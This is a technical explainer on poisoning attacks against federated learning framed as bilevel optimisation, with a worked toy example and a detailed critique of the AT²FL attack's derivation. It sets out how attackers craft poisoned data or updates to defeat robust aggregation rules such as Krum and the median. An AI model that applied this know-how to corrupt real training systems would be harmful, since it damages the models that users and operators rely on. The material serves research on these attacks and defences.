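# Optimal poisoning attacks on federated learning computed through bilevel optimisation

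## Federated learning, poisoning and bilevel problems

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting update to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for credit risk prediction. Because the server never receives the data, it cannot directly check whether an update came from honest training. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls some of the clients exploits this to spoil the shared model, either by training on false data or by sending false updates.

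A crude attacker may send random numbers, but a careful one works out which false data or false update would do the most damage to the trained model. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, which means that one problem is nested inside another. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of what to send, and the inner problem is the training procedure, which reacts to that choice. Several well-known attacks on federated learning have this form, and many defences amount to changing the inner problem so that the attacker has less to gain from the outer one.

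### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name. They had phones in mind. What people type and photograph is private and bulky, it differs from user to user, and phones are often offline or on slow connections. Training therefore proceeds in rounds, and only some of the clients take part in each. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, divides a round into five steps:

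1. **Client selection.** The server samples $n$ clients from those that are eligible.
2. **Broadcast.** The server sends them the current global model, a vector of parameters $w_t$, together with a training program.
3. **Client computation.** Client $k$ starts from $w_t$, trains on its own data for a few passes and arrives at a local model $w_t^k$. Its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_t^k - w_t$.
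4. **Aggregation.** The server applies an aggregation rule $A$ to the updates and gets a single vector $A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)$.
5. **Model update.** The server moves the global model by that vector, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$, so that $w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)$. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

In the original algorithm, federated averaging, $A$ is a mean weighted by the number of examples each client holds. Depending on the paper, a client sends a gradient, the change in its parameters, or its whole local model. If every client takes exactly one gradient step from the shared model, averaging the gradients is equivalent to averaging the resulting models. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps before reporting, which breaks the exact equivalence but cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

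In each round, the server sends the current model to the clients it selects, so an attacker who controls any of them can see the state of training. But the attacker can act only in rounds where the server selects a malicious client. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, estimate that a realistic phone deployment has ten million clients or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 selected per round. In rounds of 100, an attacker who controls 1% of the clients has one selected on average, and none in more than a third of rounds.

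### Aggregation rules

The mean is the usual aggregation rule and in theory the easiest to attack. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can force any weighted average with non-zero weights to equal any vector it likes. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or a fault.) To make the plain mean of $n$ clients' updates equal $U$, the malicious client sends $nU$ minus the sum of everyone else's updates. It must know that sum to hit $U$ exactly, but it can do damage without knowing it.

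A robust aggregation rule is designed to limit the influence of outlying or malicious updates. One natural rule is to pick the update with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed how two or more malicious clients can defeat it. All but one of the malicious clients send vectors very far from the honest updates, which pulls the average of all the updates towards them, and the last one sends exactly that average. The server picks this update because the average minimises the summed squared distance.

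**Krum**, the rule they proposed, leaves distant vectors out of the sum. Suppose that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious. Krum gives update $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$, and outputs the update with the lowest score. Later papers sometimes count one neighbour more: *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards the $f$ furthest vectors where the original discards $f+1$. The convergence guarantee of 2017 needs $2f+2<n$. It also needs the honest updates to scatter little compared with the length of the true gradient, and this second condition weakens as training goes on, because gradients shrink near a minimum while the scatter need not. Blanchard and colleagues say plainly that malicious clients can exploit the noise there to bias the server's choice.

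Krum keeps only one update, so it discards almost all the honest ones. **Multi-Krum** averages $m$ updates instead. In the 2017 version, the server runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until it has $m$ of them. A faster version scores every update once and averages the $m$ with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for the repeated version and left the faster one open. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that the faster version is robust, under a newer definition of robustness. In ordinary use, Multi-Krum is much more accurate than Krum. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, spread over 1,000 clients with non-IID data (each client's data came from a different distribution). The mean reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%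 and Krum 46.9%.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the **coordinate-wise median** and the **trimmed mean**, which treat each model parameter separately. For each parameter, the median rule takes the median of the $n$ values received. The trimmed mean sorts the values, removes a fraction $\beta$ of them at each end and averages the remaining $(1-2\beta)n$. In experiments the server often removes exactly $f$ values at each end, which assumes that it knows how many clients are malicious. Unlike Krum, both rules can output a vector that no client sent.

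Yin and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every rule. Suppose that each of $n$ clients holds $s$ independent examples from one common distribution, that a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, and that the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Then no algorithm can bring the error in the learned parameters below the order of

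$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The trimmed mean attains this order, and so does the median when clients hold enough data relative to their number. The right-hand term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as honest clients join. The left-hand term stays put for as long as the malicious fraction does. Some damage is therefore always available, and an optimal attack is an attempt to collect all of it.

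**Norm bounding** limits the length of an update without changing its direction. For a threshold $M$, the server replaces each $\Delta$ by $\Delta / \max(1, \lVert\Delta\rVert/M)$ and averages the results. Sun and colleagues started from the simpler rule of discarding any update longer than $M$, which has the same effect as shrinking against an attacker who knows $M$, since that attacker will never exceed it. In their tests on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A threshold of 3 stopped an attack that tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

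All these rules except the mean need access to individual updates. Some deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so the comparisons that Krum or the median relies on are no longer straightforward. Norm bounding is easier to combine with secure aggregation. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove that a hidden number lies within bounds, though in 2019 an efficient version was still a research problem.

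### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the malicious clients' training data, and the clients then train normally and send the resulting updates. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the updates directly. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because a client that can send any update can send the one that training on poisoned data would have produced.

In the attack that Sun and colleagues tested, the attacker privately trains a corrupted model $w^*$ and sends $b(w^* - w_t)$, where the factor $b$ cancels the dilution from averaging. With 30 equally large clients in a round and a server learning rate of 1, $b$ is 30. If the honest updates are small, the new global model lands close to $w^*$ in a single round. A client that trains normally on false data cannot scale up its update this way. It remains unsettled how much more an attacker can do by choosing the update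 than by corrupting the data, and Bareilles and colleagues point to work suggesting equivalences between attacks on gradients and attacks on data.

An untargeted attack is meant to raise the model's error on all inputs. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on chosen inputs while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact, so that nobody notices. A backdoor is a targeted attack tied to a feature of the input, such as stripes in the background of a car picture or a small pattern the attacker adds. The usual measure of an untargeted attack is its attack impact, which is the model's accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy under it.

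Researchers differ on whether targeted or untargeted attacks deserve more worry. Sun and colleagues focused on targeted attacks because a general loss of accuracy is easy to detect. Two years later, Shejwalkar and colleagues focused on untargeted attacks, arguing that they affect many users and can go unnoticed for a long time. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both papers. The two positions are compatible if the loss of accuracy is small enough, since a drop of one or two percentage points may look like an ordinary bad training run.

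Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with full knowledge sees the honest clients' updates before choosing its own, while one with partial knowledge sees only what the malicious clients hold. Proofs of robustness, such as that of Blanchard and colleagues, normally assume full knowledge, because a guarantee against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one that knows less. However, an attack result that depends on full knowledge is weaker evidence about real systems.

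### Bilevel problems and the hypergradient

A bilevel problem has the solution of another optimisation problem among its constraints. In general form,

$$\max_{x \in X} \; F\bigl(x, w^*(x)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(x) \in \arg\min_{w} \; G(x, w).$$

The attacker chooses $x$ from a set $X$ of permitted values. The upper level, $F$, measures the damage, and the lower level, $G$, represents the system that responds. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied the same structure in 1934 as a market in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will then do what is best for itself.

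*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) formulates data poisoning with $x$ as the set of false examples, $G$ as the training loss on clean and false examples together, and $F$ as the resulting model's loss on a clean validation set. For model poisoning, $x$ is the false update and the lower level is the aggregation rule. Several of the rules above are themselves minimisations. The mean minimises the summed squared distance to the updates, the median minimises the summed absolute distance in each coordinate, and Krum minimises a score over the finite list of updates received.

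When the lower-level problem has a closed-form solution, the attacker can substitute it into $F$ and solve an ordinary single-level problem. Model training seldom has such a solution. The attacker can still improve $x$ in small steps if it can compute the hypergradient, which is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $x$ when the model retrains in response to each change in $x$. The implicit function theorem gives this derivative under certain conditions. $F$ must be differentiable and $G$ twice continuously differentiable. For each $x$ near the current one, $G$ must have a single minimiser $w^*(x)$, and it must lie in the interior of the allowed region. The Hessian $\nabla^2_{ww}G$, the matrix of second derivatives of $G$ with respect to $w$, must be invertible at that minimiser.

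The derivation starts from the fact that the slope is zero at a minimum: $\nabla_w G(x, w^*(x)) = 0$. Since this holds for every nearby $x$, its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero too:

$$\nabla^2_{wx} G + \nabla^2_{ww} G \, \frac{dw^*}{dx} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dw^*}{dx} = -\bigl(\nabla^2_{ww} G\bigr)^{-1} \nabla^2_{wx} G.$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{wx}G$ records how hard a change in $x$ pushes on the model, and the inverse Hessian converts the push into a movement. A steep bowl moves little and a shallow one moves far. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient,

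$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \nabla_x F - \bigl(\nabla^2_{wx} G\bigr)^{\top} \bigl(\nabla^2_{ww} G\bigr)^{-1} \nabla_w F.$$

Zhao and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. In many attacks $F$ depends on $x$ only through the model, so $\nabla_x F$ is zero and omitting the minus sign reverses the attacker's gradient.

Federated learning can violate each of the conditions. The median has kinks where the middle value passes from one client to another, and Krum's output jumps when it selects a different update. A neural network's loss has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting point, so $w^*(x)$ is not properly a function of $x$. The loss also stays constant along some directions in parameter space, and there the Hessian has no inverse. A common fix is to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which makes the answer approximate.

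The size of the Hessian is a further obstacle. McMahan and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits that is small by present standards, but it has 1,663,370 parameters, so its Hessian has about 2.8 trillion entries. Attacks on networks therefore either solve the linear system approximately or, like the back-gradient method of *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), avoid solving the inner problem exactly.

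The bilevel form came to poisoning through work on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) looked for the single false training point that would do the most harm. They maximised the classifier's loss on a validation set, subject to the constraint that the classifier be optimally trained on data including the false point. They computed the derivative by the implicit method just described. It is valid only while the same training points define the margin, so they moved the false point in small fixed steps and retrained after each one. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images, a single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started from an ordinary image with the wrong label, which did much less harm before it was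 optimised. The attacker knew all of the training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case.

### Ten numbers under the mean

A model with a single parameter shows all the parts at work. Nine honest clients send the values 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, whose average is 1. One malicious client sends $a$, which has to lie between −5 and 5. The server takes the mean, which is the $w$ that minimises

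$$G(a, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} (w - x_i)^2 + (w - a)^2,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_9$ are the honest values. The attacker wants to push $w$ as far as possible from the honest average, so its objective is $F = (w-1)^2$.

The honest values add up to 9, so the lower level has the solution $w = (9+a)/10$. Each unit that the attacker adds to $a$ moves the model by a tenth of a unit: $dw/da = 0.1$. The implicit formula gives the same result without using the solution. The second derivative of $G$ with respect to $w$ is 20, because ten squared terms contribute 2 each. The mixed derivative is −2, because only the last term contains $a$. Hence

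$$\frac{dw}{da} = -\frac{1}{20}\times(-2) = 0.1.$$

Without the minus sign the answer would be −0.1, and the attacker would believe that raising $a$ lowers the mean.

Substituting the solution into the objective gives $F = (a-1)^2/100$, which is zero at $a = 1$ and rises on both sides, so its maximum must lie at one end of the permitted interval. At $a = 5$ the mean is 1.4 and the damage is 0.16. At $a = -5$ the mean is 0.4 and the damage is 0.36, so the attacker sends −5. With the median instead of the mean, the same attack would move the model by only 0.05.

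Without the bound on $a$, the problem has no solution, because the attacker can always do more damage by sending a larger value. By the construction of Blanchard and colleagues, a client that wanted the mean to be 100 would send 991. An optimal attack on the mean is therefore always optimal relative to some limit, whether the attacker sets it to avoid notice or the server enforces it by clipping.

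The attacker does not need to know the honest average exactly. If it were some other number $\mu$, the damage would be $(a-\mu)^2/100$, and −5 would be the better endpoint for the attacker whenever $\mu$ is positive. An attacker with partial knowledge therefore only needs to guess the sign of $\mu$ correctly. A model with a million parameters requires a million such guesses, but the same reasoning explains why attacks can work with rough estimates of the direction of the honest clients' updates.

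### What "optimal" can mean

Papers on poisoning use the word "optimal" in at least three senses, and the sense used affects what their results prove. One is a global solution, which is the best of all permitted choices. In the example it is $a = -5$, which can be proved by comparing the two ends of the interval. Such a proof is generally infeasible when the lower level contains a neural network.

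Even for aggregation rules alone, exact worst cases are hard to find. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's error as the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. They define the worst case as the supremum of this ratio over every possible set of vectors and every choice of which clients are honest. For Krum and Multi-Krum, they have only bounds on this supremum. With ten clients, of which one may be malicious, the bounds are 0.8 and about 6.6 for Krum, and 0.5 and about 2.6 for Multi-Krum averaging nine updates. A real attacker has less freedom than this definition allows, because it cannot choose the honest updates.

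Following the hypergradient uphill leads at best to a local solution, which is one that no small change improves. In the example the hypergradient is $0.02(a-1)$. An attacker who starts at $a = 2$ climbs to 5 and stops there, with less than half of the available damage. One who starts by copying the honest average, $a = 1$, never moves because the gradient there is zero. Biggio and colleagues claim only that their attack finds good local maxima. Restarting from several points helps in one dimension but gives less assurance in a million dimensions.

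In the third sense, an attack is optimal if it is the best member of a restricted family. Suppose the attacker decides in advance to send $a = 1 + \gamma$ with $\gamma$ positive, and searches only for the best $\gamma$. The search gives $\gamma = 4$, so again $a = 5$ and the damage is 0.16. Restarting the search cannot help here, because the family excludes values below 1, where a better attack lies. Attacks on large models often fix a direction in this way and optimise only the distance. The search then takes little computation, but the quality of the result depends on the chosen direction.

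When the server bounds the norm of updates, the attack by Sun and colleagues trains a corrupted model within a small ball around the current one, then scales the resulting update up to the permitted norm. They acknowledge that this may not be the best single-round attack, since the attacker could search directly for the worst update within the bound. They add that an attacker who expects to take part in several rounds might do better by planning across them.

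## Sun and colleagues' bilevel attack on federated multi-task learning

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020) took the bilevel formulation from support vector machines and applied it to federated learning. (Gan Sun, the first author, is not the Sun who tested norm bounding against backdoors in 2019.) Their attacker puts false examples into the training data of some clients. The lower-level problem is federated training on the clean and false examples together, and the upper-level objective is the loss of chosen victims. They call their method for solving this bilevel problem AT²FL, short for "attack on federated learning".

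In the system Sun and colleagues attacked, each client has its own model instead of sharing a global one, and the server keeps a matrix that describes how the clients' models are related. An attacker may therefore be able to damage one particular client's model through false data on a different client, a method that does not exist under federated averaging.

The closest precedent is *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, in which Zhao, An and colleagues (2018) attacked related models with a method called PATOM. Like AT²FL, PATOM derives the attacker's gradient from the optimality conditions of the training problem. Sun and colleagues point out that, unlike AT²FL, PATOM assumes that all the data are in one place and ignores the communication overhead between clients.

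### One model per client

Multi-task learning fits several related models together, so that each benefits from the others' data. Smith, Chiang and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for non-IID data in *Federated Multi-Task Learning* (2017). People walk and sit differently from one another, so a single activity detector for everyone's phone fits nobody very well, while a detector trained on only one person's data has few examples to learn from. In their tests on motion data from 30 people's phones, a single global model misclassified 2.23% of examples, separate local models 1.34% and multi-task models 0.46%. When the task was to tell two types of vehicle apart using data from 23 roadside sensors, the error rates were 13.4%, 7.81% and 6.59%.

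Suppose that there are $m$ clients, and that client $\ell$ holds $n_\ell$ examples. Each example consists of a vector $x$ of $d$ features and a label $y$. The client's model is a weight vector $w_\ell$, and its prediction for $x$ is $w_\ell^\top x$. Sun and colleagues take over from Smith and colleagues the objective

$$\min_{W,\Omega}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell} L\bigl(w_\ell^\top x_\ell^i,\, y_\ell^i\bigr) \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname{tr}\bigl(W\Omega W^\top\bigr) \;+\; \lambda_2 \lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

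$W$ is the matrix whose columns are the $m$ weight vectors, and $\Omega$ is the $m \times m$ relationship matrix. The first term is the clients' training loss, and the last term keeps all weights small. The middle term couples the clients. It equals $\lambda_1$ times the sum of $\Omega(s,t)\, w_s^\top w_t$ over all pairs of clients, so a negative entry $\Omega(s,t)$ lowers the objective when clients $s$ and $t$ have similar weights. The simplest case pulls every client towards the average of all weight vectors, and every off-diagonal entry of its $\Omega$ is $-1/m$.

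Smith and colleagues' algorithm, MOCHA, trains the models by alternating between updates to $W$ and $\Omega$. The clients first improve their weights using their own data while $\Omega$ is fixed. The server then updates $\Omega$ with $W$ fixed, which it can do without seeing any data because the best $\Omega$ depends only on the weights. The method needs convex losses, and Smith and colleagues say that it does not apply to deep networks in its present form. Sun and colleagues' attack has the same limit. They derive it for the squared loss, $(w^\top x - y)^2$, in regression and for the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, in classification with labels $1$ and $-1$.

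The objective that Sun and colleagues print needs another condition, because it minimises over $\Omega$ without constraining it. If $\Omega$ may be any positive semidefinite matrix, the coupling term can never be negative, so the best choice is $\Omega = 0$, which removes the coupling between clients. Smith and colleagues treat $\Omega$ as given in this version of the objective and learn it only in other versions, which have constraints or extra penalties.

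### The dual form

The clients solve the equivalent dual problem, which has one variable $\alpha_\ell^i$ for each training example, instead of optimising the weights directly. The dual variable measures how strongly that example influences the model. At the optimum under the squared loss, it equals twice the prediction error, $2(y - w^\top x)$. Under the hinge loss, $y\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 for an example that the model classifies correctly by more than the required margin.

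Let $v_\ell = \sum_i \alpha_\ell^i x_\ell^i$ be the combined pull of client $\ell$'s examples, and let $X\alpha$ be the long vector that stacks $v_1,\dots,v_m$. With $\Omega$ fixed, the dual problem is

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell} L^*(-\alpha_\ell^i) \;+\; \lambda_1 R^*(X\alpha).$$

The star marks the convex conjugate, which for a function $f$ is $f^*(u) = \max_z\,(uz - f(z))$. For the squared loss, $L^*(-\alpha) = -y\alpha + \alpha^2/4$. For the hinge loss, it is $-y\alpha$ as long as $y\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and infinite otherwise. The second term collects the two penalties of the original objective. Written out, $R^*(X\alpha) = \tfrac14 \sum_{s,t} M(s,t)\, v_s^\top v_t$, with

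$$M = \Bigl(\Omega + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1} I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

In the dual, then, the inverse of the relationship matrix does the coupling. The same matrix appears in the formula that recovers the weights from the dual variables:

$$w_t = c \sum_{s=1}^{m} M(t,s)\, v_s .$$

The original objective gives $c = 1/(2\lambda_1)$ and a coefficient of $1/\lambda_1$ on $R^*$, where Sun and colleagues have $\lambda_1$. Their experiments use $\lambda_1 = 0.001$, so the two coefficients differ by a factor of a million. Rescaling the dual variables could account for the difference, but then the loss terms would need rescaling too. The slip does not affect which client influences which, because that depends on $M$.

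The dual suits federated learning because the server needs only $v_\ell$ from client $\ell$. The client sends these $d$ numbers, however many examples it holds, and receives its new weights in return.

### Targets, sources and the bilevel program

Let $T$ be the set of target clients, whose models the attacker wants to ruin, and $S$ the set of source clients, whose training data it can add to. Sun and colleagues distinguish three attacks by how the two sets overlap:

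- In a **direct attack**, $T = S$. The attacker feeds false examples to the very clients that it wants to harm, for instance by supplying counterfeit sensor readings to their phones.
- In an **indirect attack**, $T \cap S = \varnothing$. The attacker has no access to any target and can reach the targets only through the coupling between clients.
- In a **hybrid attack**, the attacker poisons some targets and some other clients at the same time. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues draw the sources for this attack at random from all clients.

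Write $D_\ell$ for the clean data of client $\ell$ and $\hat D_\ell$ for the $\hat n_\ell$ false examples added to it, with $\hat n_\ell = 0$ for every client outside $S$. The optimal attack solves

$$\max_{\{\hat D_s\,:\,s\in S\}} \; \sum_{t\in T} L_t(D_t, w_t)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (\alpha, W, \Omega) \in \arg\min \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_\ell+\hat n_\ell}\, L_\ell^*\bigl(D_\ell \cup \hat D_\ell\bigr) + \lambda_1 R^*(X\alpha).$$

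In the constraint, Sun and colleagues print the intersection of the clean and false data, $D_\ell \cap \hat D_\ell$, which would normally be empty and leave the clients nothing to train on. They clearly mean the union, because they describe the training set as clean and injected points together, and they print the union when they restate the problem later.

The upper level measures the targets' loss on their own clean training data. Biggio and colleagues had used a separate validation set, which better reflects the errors on new examples that an attacker wants to cause. An attack on the training loss may therefore keep raising that loss without raising the test error any further.

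The attacker's variables are whole examples, but the server receives only the vectors $v_\ell$ that result from them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and backdoors, points out that attacks on federated learning do not have to be "clean-label". A false example needs a plausible label when people inspect the training data, but nobody does so here, so the label can be anything.

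### The AT²FL algorithm

The program has no closed-form solution, so AT²FL moves the false examples uphill in small steps. It changes only their features and leaves their labels as they were at the start. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. **Start.** The attacker gives every source client its quota of false examples, with random features, labels and dual variables. The server starts from an initial $\Omega$.
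2. **Dual updates.** Every client picks one of its clean examples at random and changes that example's dual variable by the amount that most improves the dual objective. A source client does the same for one of its false examples.
3. **Server update.** The server computes new weights $W$ and a new relationship matrix $\Omega$ from the latest dual variables.
4. **Attack step.** Each source client moves its false examples along the gradient of the targets' loss, $\hat x \leftarrow \operatorname{Proj}\bigl(\hat x + \eta\,\nabla_{\hat x} F\bigr)$, where $F$ is the upper-level objective and $\eta$ is a step size. The projection leaves $\hat x$ alone if its length is at most $r$ and otherwise shrinks it to length $r$. The algorithm then returns to step 2.

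The limit $r$ serves the same purpose as the interval from −5 to 5 in the example with ten numbers. Sun and colleagues do not report the value of $r$ they used or give a formula for the server's update of $\Omega$.

In step 2, the change $\Delta\alpha$ to a dual variable has an exact solution for both losses. For the squared loss it is

$$\Delta\alpha = \frac{y - w_\ell^\top x - \tfrac12\alpha}{\tfrac12 + \lambda_1 M(\ell,\ell)\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

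The numerator is zero when $\alpha$ equals twice the prediction error, as it should be at the optimum. Sun and colleagues print $x^\top x\,\alpha$, which is only the example's own contribution to the prediction, instead of the full prediction $w_\ell^\top x$. This looks like another misprint, because their minimisation problem for $\Delta\alpha$ uses the full prediction.

AT²FL takes an attack step after each round of dual updates, rather than training the lower level to completion as Biggio and colleagues' method does. This saves a great deal of computation, but the early attack steps are based on a model that is far from trained.

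### The gradient

The attack step needs to know how a target's loss changes when a false example moves. The example influences the target's loss only through the target's weights, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_{\hat x_s} L_t(D_t, w_t) = \nabla_{w_t} L_t(D_t, w_t)\cdot \nabla_{\hat x_s} w_t .$$

The first factor is easy to compute. Under the squared loss, each clean example $(x,y)$ of the target contributes $2(w_t^\top x - y)\,x$ to it. Under the hinge loss, each example contributes $-y\,x$ if $y\,w_t^\top x$ is below 1, and nothing if it is above 1.

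For the second factor, Sun and colleagues hold $\Omega$ constant and arrive at

$$\nabla_{\hat x_s} w_t = \Delta\hat\alpha_s\, \Omega(t,s),$$

where $\Delta\hat\alpha_s$ is the latest change in the false example's dual variable. For the squared loss, the complete gradient for one clean example of the target is therefore $2(w_t^\top x - y)\,x\,\Delta\hat\alpha_s\,\Omega(t,s)$. For the hinge loss they print $y\,x\,\Delta\hat\alpha_s\,\Omega(t,s)$, without the minus sign and without the condition that $y\,w_t^\top x$ be below 1. An attacker who followed the hinge formula to the letter in a direct attack would usually move the false examples so as to lower the targets' loss. Since direct attacks in their tests raised the error on the phone data from about 3% to 29%, the code probably has the right sign.

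The factor $\Omega(t,s)$ expresses the central idea of the indirect attack. A false example on client $s$ changes $v_s$, the vector that the client sends to the server. The server mixes $v_s$ into the weights of every other client in proportion to how closely it estimates the two are related. If it estimates that $s$ and $t$ are unrelated, changes on $s$ do not affect $t$. The idea is sound, but the formula does not follow from Sun and colleagues' starting equations.

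### Testing the derivation

Their map from dual variables to weights says that $w_t = c\sum_s M(t,s)\,v_s$, and the false example enters $v_s$ as $\hat\alpha_s \hat x_s$. If all dual variables stay as they are while $\hat x_s$ moves, the derivative is

$$\nabla_{\hat x_s} w_t = c\, M(t,s)\,\hat\alpha_s\, I .$$

The printed formula differs from this by using $\Omega$ instead of its regularised inverse $M$, and the latest change in the dual variable instead of the dual variable itself.

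With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, as in the experiments, $M = (\Omega + I)^{-1}$. When the entries of $\Omega$ are small, $M$ is close to $I - \Omega$, so its off-diagonal entries are roughly those of $\Omega$ with the opposite sign. An indirect attack that used $\Omega(t,s)$ would then push its false examples in the wrong direction. A direct attack within a single client would not, because the diagonal entries of both matrices are positive.

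An entry of $\Omega$ can also be zero when the same entry of $M$ is not. Suppose the penalty $(w_1-w_2)^2 + (w_2-w_3)^2$ ties client 1 to client 2 and client 2 to client 3. Then $\Omega(1,3) = 0$, but with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$, $M(1,3)$ is 1/8, half of $M(1,2)$. False data on client 3 affect client 1 through client 2, and the printed formula omits this effect.

The formula is nearly right for another version of multi-task learning that Smith and colleagues describe, which has $\operatorname{tr}(W\Omega^{-1}W^\top)$ in the objective. In that version $\Omega$ is a covariance matrix whose diagonal sums to 1, and a positive entry means that two clients' weights resemble each other. If the two penalties have equal weight, the matrix that mixes the clients is $\Omega(\Omega+I)^{-1}$, which is close to $\Omega$ when $\Omega$ is small. Smith and colleagues used a version of this kind in their experiments.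 Sun and colleagues caption their pictures of $\Omega$ as "correlation matrices" and explain the success of indirect attacks by high correlation. Both fit the covariance version much better than the objective they print, so they may have run the covariance version and printed the other.

Using $\Delta\hat\alpha_s$, the change in the dual variables, is harder to defend. As the lower level approaches its optimum, these changes shrink to zero, but the dual variables themselves do not. Under the squared loss, the gradient as printed therefore vanishes once the models have finished training, wherever the false examples lie, so the algorithm can stop without having found a local maximum of the damage.

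This factor may come from *Distributed Multi-Task Relationship Learning* (Liu, Pan and Ho, 2016), which describes a similar system without the extra penalty $\lambda_2\lVert W\rVert_F^2$. Its formula for the weights mixes the clients by the entries of $\Omega^{-1}$, which supports the use of the inverse. In each round, however, the server adds to $w_t$ the latest changes in the clients' contributions, each multiplied by the matching entry of $\Omega^{-1}$, instead of recomputing the weights from scratch. Differentiating this addition with respect to $\hat x_s$ gives the change in the dual variable times a relationship entry, which is the form that Sun and colleagues print. If so, their gradient describes the effect of a false example on a single round of training, while the bilevel program requires its effect on the finished model.

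Sun and colleagues' expression for $\Delta\alpha$ under the hinge loss lacks its last term, which subtracts the old value, so it gives the new value of the dual variable instead of the change. If they inserted this expression into the gradient, the factor was the full dual variable after all, as the map requires. The step that adds the expression to the old value would then be wrong.

**What the other clients do in response.** Even the version with $M$ and the full dual variable is only part of the true derivative. When a false example moves, the models change, the prediction errors change, and with them every dual variable in the system. For the squared loss, the implicit formula for the hypergradient takes all of this into account. Let $C$ be the block-diagonal matrix whose $\ell$-th block is the sum of $xx^\top$ over client $\ell$'s examples, clean and false. Leaving aside the averaging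 over each client's examples, the Hessian of the training problem is $2\bigl(C + \lambda_1 M^{-1}\otimes I_d\bigr)$, where $\otimes\, I_d$ means that each entry of $M^{-1}$ multiplies a $d\times d$ identity matrix. If $B_{ts}$ is the block of the inverse Hessian that links clients $t$ and $s$, then

$$\nabla_{\hat x_s} w_t = B_{ts}\,\bigl(\hat\alpha_s I - 2\,\hat x_s w_s^\top\bigr).$$

Deleting $C$ and the second term in the brackets gives back $c\,M(t,s)\,\hat\alpha_s I$. The matrix $C$ represents the resistance of the data: when something pushes a client's weights away from their best fit, the client's own examples pull them back. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.001, this resistance probably far outweighs the penalties, and deleting $C$ is then a poor approximation. If each client has enough data to determine its own weights, the link between two different clients becomes

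$$B_{ts} \approx -\tfrac12\,\lambda_1\,\Omega(t,s)\,C_t^{-1}C_s^{-1}.$$

Under weak penalties, the strength of an indirect attack therefore scales with $\Omega(t,s)$, as Sun and colleagues state, although the objective they print gives the opposite sign. It also scales with $\lambda_1$, which would help explain why their indirect attacks did far less harm than direct ones.

The exact derivative requires the data of all clients, because $C$ depends on them, while the approximation needs only the targets' data. An attacker who could see everyone's data could have computed it exactly. One of the datasets, on Parkinson's disease, has 42 patients with 16 measurements each, so the coupled model has 672 weights, and a laptop can invert a matrix of that size in well under a second.

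These formulas all hold $\Omega$ constant, but in the bilevel program it is part of the lower level and changes in response to the attack. In the covariance version, the server computes $\Omega$ from $(W^\top W)^{1/2}$. If the false data move the source's weights away from the target's, the server will estimate a weaker relationship between them, and less of the damage will reach the target. An attacker who treats $\Omega$ as constant does not foresee this. The attack could also strengthen the estimated relationship. Zhao, An and colleagues found that the tasks under attack are always strongly correlated, and suggested that defenders could use this as a clue.

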